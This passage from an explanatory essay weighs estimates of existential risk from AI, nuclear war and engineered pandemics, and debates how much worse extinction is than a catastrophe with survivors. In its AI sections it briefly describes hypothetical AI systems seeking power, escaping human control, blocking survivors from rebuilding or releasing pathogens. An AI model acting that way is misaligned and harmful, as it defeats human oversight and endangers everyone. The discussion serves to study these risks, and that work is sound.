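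The effect on the probability of war is less direct. Military planners tend to assume the worst when they can't verify what weapons the other side has, and a government that fears losing its own weapons in a first strike has more reason to act on a warning like the one Petrov received. These are good reasons to think the danger has grown, but nobody can say by how much. The expiry date had been public since 2021, so forecasters may already have allowed for it.

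### What survival so far shows

The United States has had a nuclear-armed rival since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two have never fought a nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 10% a year, the probability of 77 years without war would have been about 0.03%, so we can be fairly confident that the rate was lower. At 1% a year that probability is 46%, and at 0.1% it is 93%. Both rates fit the record, but over the next century the higher one implies a 63% chance of war and the lower one about 10%.

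We can learn even less from our survival when a disaster would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe the other outcome. If each of 1,000 planets like Earth had a 50% chance of losing all its people within a century, about 500 would still be inhabited at the end of it, and historians on every one would find an unbroken record of survival. They would find the same record if their planet had never been in danger. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

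Philosophers disagree about how much evidence this effect destroys. John Leslie imagined a man facing a firing squad of expert marksmen who all miss. The man could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, suppose 500 of the planets are perfectly safe and the other 500 have the 50% risk. After a century, people remain on all 500 safe planets and about 250 dangerous ones, so the chance that a randomly chosen inhabited planet is safe has risen from one-half to two-thirds.

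By this reasoning, survival is weak evidence of safety, since a century of it has only moved the odds of safety from even to two to one. The reasoning also depends on treating Earth as a random draw from many inhabited planets. We know of only one inhabited planet, and philosophers disagree about whether we may reason about it this way.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because even the worst modelled war would probably leave hundreds of millions of people to record it. The decades without a nuclear war are therefore close to ordinary evidence of how likely one is. The dispute matters more for threats that could kill everyone, such as loss of control over AI, but powerful AI is so new that there is hardly any record of surviving it.

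### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by dividing it into steps and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar, in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out his first four steps:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically: 65%.
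2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power and cause enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65%.

Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that the damage would grow until humanity permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Including these brought the final estimate to about 5%.

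This method is useful because critics can see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can replace the 40% with 10% and get a total of a little over 1%. But errors multiply too, and few people could defend their estimate for any of these steps to within ten percentage points. Raising each of the first five figures by ten points increases the total from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 2%.

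A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's leaves out wars in which armed forces use AI, so it doesn't cover the whole risk. People often hesitate to put a step above 90% even when it is nearly certain, and in a long chain this caution can make the final estimate much too low. Another error is to judge each step on its own and forget that the same cause could make several of them happen together.

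### Asking experts

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. These figures are one scholar's judgement. He offered them as orders of magnitude and warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

A survey depends less on one person's outlook. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some respondents answered a narrower question, about the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the inconsistency suggests that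 many answers were rough expressions of concern rather than calculations.

The format of a question can matter even more. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought specialists would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

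Experts know more than the public about how a threat works, but AI developers have no special experience of predicting how societies respond to danger. Self-selection is also a problem, because people who think a technology will be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it.

Individual insiders have given some of the highest figures. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate can be compared with a survey because it is for a specific outcome and period, while Amodei's could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

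### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' proven skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates by talking to each other.

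*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the number of questions at 59. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups for a second round of debate and revision.

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward for accuracy because the outcomes won't be known until then. Hadshar explains that for the long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts and scored better the closer they came. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

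The experts and superforecasters did not converge. The median expert finished with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Participants who expected more danger from AI also tended to expect more from nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the details of each threat.

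Participants disagreed partly over whether an AI could or would kill people in remote places. Those who gave high figures also pointed to the risk of AI quickly improving itself. Neither side could settle these questions with an experiment.

But lack of evidence doesn't fully explain why months of argument changed so little. If two people respect each other's judgement and neither has decisive evidence, each has reason to move towards the other's view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more when they were less likely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how much risk other participants saw.

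Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One said written comment threads were a poor way to work through such complex disagreements. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for replies that they had forgotten the details. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than its length implies. A few hours of conversation between two well-prepared opponents might have achieved more.

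The choice of experts also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that puts unusual emphasis on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the biological specialists were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 specialists answered the final survey on engineered pathogens. Their median estimate for extinction, 1%, is 100 times the superforecasters' figure, but seven people are too few to tell us much about the profession.

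The biological forecasts were also hard to reconcile. Specialists thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 than superforecasters did. But the specialists' median forecast was zero bioweapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, lower than the superforecasters' forecast. The specialists may have expected the danger to come later or by a route the organisers had not asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Williams also considers the simpler possibility that some forecasters had not connected their overall estimates to the events that would have to produce them.

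### Which group to believe

Reciprocal scores seem to support the low estimates, because the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also saw less risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Their scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than skill at predicting what will happen by 2100.

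The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

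Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with a person's views about the long run, as the participants who were right about 2024 included both optimists and pessimists about 2100. These results therefore don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

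The superforecasters' underestimate still gives some reason to raise their figure for AI. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if cheap AI could replace all human labour by 2070, up from the 0.225% they had given without that condition. If progress since 2022 has made such AI more likely by 2070, by their own reasoning the risk is higher than they said. That would be a reason to raise their estimate part of the way towards 1%, still well below the experts' figure.

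### The Lancet Commission and the other estimates

The Lancet Commission presented its report in Berlin in October 2026. It named 17 threats to health and judged that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century. According to press accounts, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while superforecasters put it at 2.1%. Their estimates for extinction were 3% and 0.4%, respectively.

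Anderson traces the Commission's figures to the 2022 tournament, and they match its published medians of 12%, 2.13%, 3% and 0.38%. Citing the Commission and the tournament as separate sources therefore counts the same forecasts twice. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

The Commission also labels the threat differently. The tournament's question covered catastrophes caused by AI in general, while the Commission lists the threat as malicious use, though its description includes loss of control. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the Commission acknowledged a "wide divergence" between forecasters. According to the article, the estimates for AI are theoretical because no malicious AI event has occurred on a global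 scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published newer estimates for nuclear and biological threats, though for much smaller disasters. In its 2024 nuclear study, experts gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1%. In its 2025 biological study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of these experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested it already had. The institute has also set up a panel of experts to make repeated forecasts of AI progress.

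In the table, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000. The tournament's figures are medians, and its experts specialize in the threat in question.

| Source and date | Outcome | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
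| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | By 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | By 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or a similar permanent loss of power | No limit, or 100 years | 5% | – | – | – |
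| Institute's nuclear study, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | By 2045 | – | 1% (superforecasters), 5% (experts) | – | – |
| Institute's biological study, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | Each year | – | – | 0.3%, or 1.5% with highly capable AI (experts) | – |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Catastrophe | By 2100 | 2.1% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) | – | – | – |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | – | – | – |

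AI has the highest estimated probability of causing extinction in every row that covers all three threats. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe with survivors, while experts thought AI was. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more than 50 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, which fits the physical evidence that even a very bad war would leave survivors.

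The ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than the numbers, though the estimates share many sources and some come from people in the same circles. The estimates also vary more than the table shows. One that Hadshar collected put the chance of extinction from AI in the century to 2120 at 0.0005%. Ord's figure of 10% is 20,000 times higher, but it covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

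Participants sometimes gave high priority to risks they considered unlikely. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded relative to work on the other threats.

### Comparing different periods

Some estimates in the table cover a year and others a century, so they need converting before anyone compares them. To get through a century safely, the world has to get through each of its hundred years. If the yearly risk is p and never changes, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)^100. This equals 1 − P, where P is the risk over the whole century, so:

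p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

For P = 12%, this gives 1 − 0.88^(0.01), or about 0.13% a year. The tournament's 12% covers only the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so the exponent should be 1/78, which gives 0.16%. The biological study's 0.3% a year amounts to 26% over a century, so it is not as small as it looks beside the figures for 2100. The study's estimate is for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and COVID-19 killed far more than that.

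The yearly risk may not be constant. The AI experts in the tournament gave median probabilities of 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.04% in the 2020s, 0.24% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.15% from 2050 to 2100. The experts therefore expected the most dangerous period to fall between 2030 and 2050, which the overall average of 0.16% a year does not show.

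### Extinction and the car crash

In 2016 *The Atlantic* reported a claim by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. The comparison used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Road accidents kill about 1.3 million people worldwide each year, or about 0.018% of the population, so the ratio is between five and six.

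The 0.1% came from the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government. Its author, the economist Nicholas Stern, had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. He argued that the main good reason to give it less weight is that those generations might never exist, so he assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. He did not derive that figure from a study of nuclear war, disease or AI, so the comparison set a count of real deaths beside an assumption chosen for another purpose.

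The conclusion could still be true, depending on whose forecast one uses. The tournament experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.08% a year, more than four times the risk of dying on the road. The superforecasters' 1% is about 0.013% a year, which is lower than the road risk.

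## Weighing extinction against a catastrophe with survivors

Comparing extinction with car crashes treats it as one more way for people now alive to die, which many philosophers think leaves out most of what would be lost. Other people carry on after a car crash, and a few would carry on even after a war that killed nearly everyone, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

### Parfit's three outcomes

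In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a guess that psychologists have since tested. Parfit himself believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

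The number of deaths alone can't support Parfit's view that extinction would be far worse than a war that kills 99% of people. In a world of eight billion, such a war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone else would add only 80 million. Parfit gives those last 80 million so much weight because they could rebuild civilisation. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second.

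Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the happy lives that extinction prevented. Other people think the sum of happiness matters little and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. So a person can accept Parfit's conclusion without believing that a bigger population is always better.

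### Sagan's arithmetic and Schell's second death

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, had put numbers on the same idea a year earlier. He was answering people who saw a difference of only about a factor of ten between a war that killed several hundred million people and one that killed everybody. Sagan added the people who would never be born. He supposed that the population stays level, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. His total implies about five billion people alive at a time, roughly the population of the day:

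10 million years ÷ 100 years = 100,000 lifetimes, one after another

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

500 trillion people ÷ 500 million deaths = 1 million

By this count, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million.

The length of humanity's future is a guess. A 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books gives a million years as typical for a mammal species, which would cut the ratio to 100,000. Parfit's billion years would raise it to 100 million. Extinction is far worse at any of these lengths, so the choice of length matters less than three other assumptions: that survivors of the smaller war recover, that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, and that humanity would otherwise avoid extinction for millions of years.

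The journalist Jonathan Schell, in *The fate of the Earth* (1982), distinguished the loss of the future from the loss of the people now alive. He imagined a nuclear war that killed billions but left a few million survivors, whose descendants might one day repopulate the Earth. Then he imagined a substance that sterilised everyone and did no other harm, so that the world would slowly empty without anyone dying early. Schell called the end of the species a "second death" and thought that people overlook it because the deaths of billions are already so hard to take in.

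The sterilisation story is a good test of one's own views, but an imperfect one, because part of its horror comes from picturing the last generation growing old with nobody to look after them, which is a harm to people who exist.

Schell also argued that people must treat a possible extinction as if it were certain, because the stake is infinite in human terms and any fraction of infinity is infinite. This goes too far, since people would have to respond to a one-in-a-billion danger as they would to a one-in-two danger, and so could not use the argument to choose between precautions. Sagan treated the future at stake as enormous but finite, which at least allows risks to be compared.

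Bostrom's point about trial and error gives a more practical reason to treat extinction separately. After a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, investigators could find out how it started, and governments could change the rules for laboratories. Extinction would leave nobody to do either. This matters even to someone who cares little about the distant future, because precautions against extinction have to work without an earlier failure to learn from. Near-extinction would allow some learning, but much less than ordinary disasters do, because many of the people and institutions that could use the lesson would be gone.

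### How much depends on recovery

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors rebuilding. Let q be the probability that they do, and count the whole future that peace would allow as 1. Extinction loses all of it. Near-extinction keeps a share q and forfeits 1 − q, so extinction is worse by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − q)

If q is 90%, near-extinction means losing a tenth of the future, so extinction is ten times as bad. At 99% it is 100 times as bad, and at 50% only twice as bad. Below 50%, Parfit's judgement would reverse even for someone who valued the future as highly as he did, because most of the future would be lost in the step from peace to the war that kills 99%.

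Near-extinction also accounts for more of the expected loss of the future when recovery is less likely. At q = 90%, it accounts for more than extinction does if it is more than ten times as likely. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters thought catastrophes with survivors were much more likely than extinction for some threats but not for others. We can use their medians to calculate the chance of never recovering at which the two would matter equally, which is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of a catastrophe with survivors. For the AI experts, this is 3% ÷ (12% − 3%), or 33%.

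| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 22% | 33% |
| **Nuclear war** | 2% | 7% |
| **Engineered pandemic** | 1% | 50% |

These figures are rough, since subtracting one median from another is not strictly valid. The tournament also set its threshold for a catastrophe at the death of only 10% of humanity, and the chance of never recovering from a disaster of that size is presumably tiny. But if just one in fifty nuclear catastrophes with survivors ended civilisation for good, then by the superforecasters' estimates those wars would destroy as much of the future as the wars that killed everyone. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future therefore can't ignore whether survivors would recover.

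With AI, extinction accounts for more of the expected loss than a catastrophe with survivors only if the survivors' chance of recovery is above about 78%, using the superforecasters' estimates, or 67%, using the experts'. Recovery might be less likely than that, because an AI system that had killed a billion people and escaped human control could still be there to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

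### What is known about recovery

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction...*, Luisa Rodriguez considers whether survivors would live long enough to recover in three cases. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but buildings and the climate are unharmed, and she thinks extinction within a generation is exceedingly unlikely. In another, 90% die, infrastructure is badly damaged and the world cools sharply, and she still thinks extinction is very unlikely. In the worst, a severe nuclear winter combined with biological weapons kills 99.99% and leaves 800,000 people, and she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even then. She expects extinction to become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

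In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects the food, tools and fuel left behind by the dead to sustain some survivors for one to ten years while they learned to farm. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming and wouldn't need to learn. But modern people often do badly without their usual supplies. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, whose members died slowly in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did.

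Rodriguez also argues that survivors would live in many scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 0.99^80, or 45%, but she doubts that groups so large would be that likely to die out.

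The weak point is the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. A long winter would strike every group at once, and a pathogen that persisted in soil might too. If there were a 5% chance of a shared shock that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that such links between groups would make her figures too low. She calls the work a first step, and reports spending five to ten hours researching how people would live without modern food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

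Rodriguez's conclusion is still plausible because so few survivors would be needed. She estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. But her conclusion is only about survival, and she explicitly left out the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely. If a million people farmed by hand for the next 100,000 years, humanity would have survived without recovering.

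The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic about rebuilding. The video channel A Happier World summarises his case. If 99% of people died, the 80 million left would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, machines to take apart and copy, and probably some engineers and chemists. The video's historical examples include the Black Death, from which Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, and Hiroshima, which regained its population within a decade.

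The examples are encouraging but only loosely resemble a global catastrophe. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan and later from Japan's foreign trading partners. The video acknowledges that no past collapse killed more than 20% of the world's people. It also mentions that much of the easily reached coal that powered the first industrial countries is gone, an obstacle that earlier societies did not face.

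Recovery would depend greatly on how much industry survived. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord thinks New Zealand would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Recovery would then begin from a working modern country. But New Zealand imports much of its fuel and machinery, so it might struggle to keep that technology running.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, summarised his book chapter on the subject in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. He considers it more important to ask what ethics and politics would dominate a rebuilt world, since they might be much worse than today's. If the chance of recovery, q, is 90% and a rebuilt civilisation would be only 80% as good as the one it replaced, near-extinction keeps 72% of the future's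 expected value and loses 28%, so extinction is less than four times as bad.

The people who rebuilt would also eventually rediscover nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and have to get through the dangerous period again. They might handle it better because of what had happened to their ancestors, or worse because they had less coal and metal.

Rodriguez reports that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a collapse, is among those who think civilisation would probably collapse if half of humanity died, because essential systems depend on one another and on trade. She disagrees, as did most of the experts she spoke to. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes a wider split between people who would make preventing collapse a top priority and others who think recovery is so likely that they would rather work on preventing extinction.

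Part of the disagreement is over what counts as recovery. Getting back to steam engines would be easier than getting back to the technology of 1945, and both would be easier than regaining present living standards. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the chance of any of these. A 90% chance of recovery is convenient for arithmetic, but the evidence is also consistent with 70% or 99%, which would make extinction about three times or 100 times as bad as near-extinction, respectively.

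### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Sagan's total includes 500 trillion people who would never exist if humanity died out. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On a simple version of this view, only harm to people who do or will exist counts. Extinction by war would still be appalling because it would kill eight billion people. But the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people would be about 100 times worse than the step from that war to extinction, because the first would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill the remaining 80 million. The judgement that Parfit attributed to most people would then be correct.

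It would also follow that nothing would be wrong if human history ended because everyone chose to have no children. Parfit (2017) thought the principles behind this conclusion were deeply mistaken, but he conceded that they were not obviously mistaken, since it is hard to see how anything could be bad if it is bad for no one.

Jeff McMahan used the opposite view in a Cold War policy argument. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* maintained that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance. The Soviet Union might dominate a country that gave up its nuclear weapons, but that country's people could still have descendants, whereas a nuclear war might leave none. So the worse a war would be, the more risk of Soviet domination it made sense to accept to reduce the risk of war. The evidence that a nuclear war would leave survivors weakens this argument but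 doesn't defeat it, because the survivors might never recover.

A thought experiment by Jonathan Glover avoids the distracting sadness of Schell's sterilisation story. Everyone now alive can take a pill that makes their life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. If people refuse it, their own lives are somewhat worse but many later generations live well. Anyone who counts only people who exist in both cases should favour the pill. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse, and that the explanation must involve the people who could have had good lives but would never exist.

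Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts much of this but still rejects the conclusion. She agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sake, that coming into existence with a good life benefits the person who has it, and even that someone who never exists has missed a benefit. But she thinks McMahan also needs to claim that this kind of loss counts morally in the same way as other losses. In her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

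McMahan replies with an argument from parity. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, because of what that life would be like for the child. If a miserable life is a reason against creating someone, then a happy life should be a reason in favour. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, whereas the happy child doesn't exist in the world where it misses out, so there is nobody there for whom things have gone badly.

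The distinction is principled and fits what many people believe about having children, which is that parents owe a great deal to the children they have, but nobody owes it to a possible child to conceive it. However, it commits Roberts to saying that, other things being equal, the end of humanity is neither better nor worse than its continuation. In the Glover case, where the pill leaves everyone now alive better off, she can't say that taking it makes things worse. Some readers will accept this, and others will take it as proof that her reasoning has gone wrong.

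If every additional happy life makes the world better, as the other side holds, then a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted in *Reasons and Persons* that he had not found a theory that avoided it and solved the related problems. Sagan's ratio of a million therefore depends on a view about population that even sympathetic philosophers find hard to accept without changes.

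### Valuing humanity itself

Neither objection applies to people who want to preserve humanity for its own sake. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, attributes this approach to G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist and count humanity among them. Someone who wants to save an old cathedral doesn't usually think the world needs as many cathedrals as possible. Similarly, someone can think human extinction would be terrible without thinking that each additional person makes the world better.

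On this view, killing everyone differs sharply from killing 99% of people, because only the first ends humanity. But the difference doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future lives, so it doesn't support a ratio of a million. The view may also differ from utilitarianism on AI. If machines or greatly altered descendants replaced human beings, a utilitarian would ask whether their lives went well. Mogensen notes that someone who wants to conserve humanity would probably not regard beings very unlike us as a continuation of it.

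In a thought experiment described in The New York Review of Books, Samuel Scheffler asks us to suppose we learned that a nearby supernova would destroy the Earth in a hundred years. Everyone now alive could live out a normal life, yet Scheffler thinks the news would be profoundly depressing. He thinks searching for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions would lose much of its point, while friendship, games and physical pleasure would suffer less. If he is right, people depend on future generations more than they realise, and they have a reason beyond duty to prevent extinction.

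This reason has limits that Parfit's does not. Hardly anyone feels that today's medical research is pointless because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. The reviewer concludes that the living have reason to secure the future long enough to give their own projects a good chance, and can leave the rest to later generations. The argument also works best when people know extinction is coming. If extinction were sudden, nobody would live to find their work pointless, though a defender could say the work had lost its point whether or not anyone knew.

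Near-extinction looks worse from Scheffler's position than from Parfit's. If the survivors spent centuries growing food by hand, most present projects in science and scholarship would stop. Parfit would consider a full recovery a thousand years later almost as good as no catastrophe, but it would be of little help to a cancer researcher who wanted to contribute to a cure.

### Could extinction be good?

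All these arguments assume that the future is worth having. Mogensen cites several writers who doubt this. David Benatar argues that human lives contain so much suffering that they are not worth starting, and that it would be better if there were no more people. Paul Taylor, who defended the moral status of all living things, thought the rest of nature might greet our disappearance with a hearty "Good riddance!" Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because people torment animals.

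Most of these arguments are against a long human future, and they don't show that a catastrophe would be a good way to prevent one. Someone could agree with Benatar about creating new lives and still think that killing eight billion people would be the worst crime imaginable. The argument about animals also depends on what would happen without us. Farming would stop, but wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Mogensen points out that leaving the future to nature, or to whatever species came next, doesn't inspire much confidence either.

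The doubt still affects the size of Sagan's ratio. Late in life, Parfit wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. If, to invent some numbers, the future has a 70% chance of being very good and a 30% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3, or 40% of the value of a certainly good future. A ratio of a million would fall to 400,000. Pessimism would make much difference to the comparison only if it brought the good and bad nearly into balance, and it would make extinction an improvement only if the bad outweighed the good.

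### When high risk makes the future short

A different objection applies even if future people count and their lives would be good. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe extinction is very likely have less reason to think that preventing it is enormously valuable.

His basic model gives each century that humanity survives the same value, v, and each century the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next as well is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

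v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%. In 1980, according to the New York Review of Books, Sagan put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 60%. If that risk had continued, the expected future would have been two-thirds of a century, or about 3.3 billion people rather than 500 trillion. Sagan's 60% estimate and his figure of 500 trillion can both be right only if the risk falls a great deal for those who survive.

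Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards:

v + v(1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r

The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival brings:

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, the same proportional cut saves humanity more often, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only one century's worth of value.

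This is a long way from a million, but f × v is not always small. A 10% cut in this century's risk gains the equivalent of ten years of life for billions of people. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would also save, on average, 160 million of the people now alive, which is an excellent reason to do it. Thorstad's result casts doubt on the claim that even minute reductions are worth more than almost anything else. Reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would gain a trillionth of v. With eight billion people alive throughout the century, that is about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily be worth more.

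If later centuries are better than this one, cutting this century's risk gains more, but the gain shrinks as the risk rises. In his summary of the paper, Thorstad supposes that the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on. Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f then gains f × v ÷ r. A 10% cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20%, and 50v when it is 0.2%. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't make the gain astronomical either. In the model without growth, a permanent 10% cut in a 20% risk gains only about 0.56v.

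The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Sagan's. Suppose that the risk is r this century and falls to r′ in every century after it. Survival now brings v ÷ r′ instead of v ÷ r, so the gain is

f × r × v ÷ r′

With a 20% risk this century, a 10% cut and a later risk of 0.01%, this is 0.1 × 0.2 × v ÷ 0.0001, or 200 centuries' worth of value. The same cut is now 2,000 times as valuable as before. But the danger has to end soon, as these gains from a 10% cut show:

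| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
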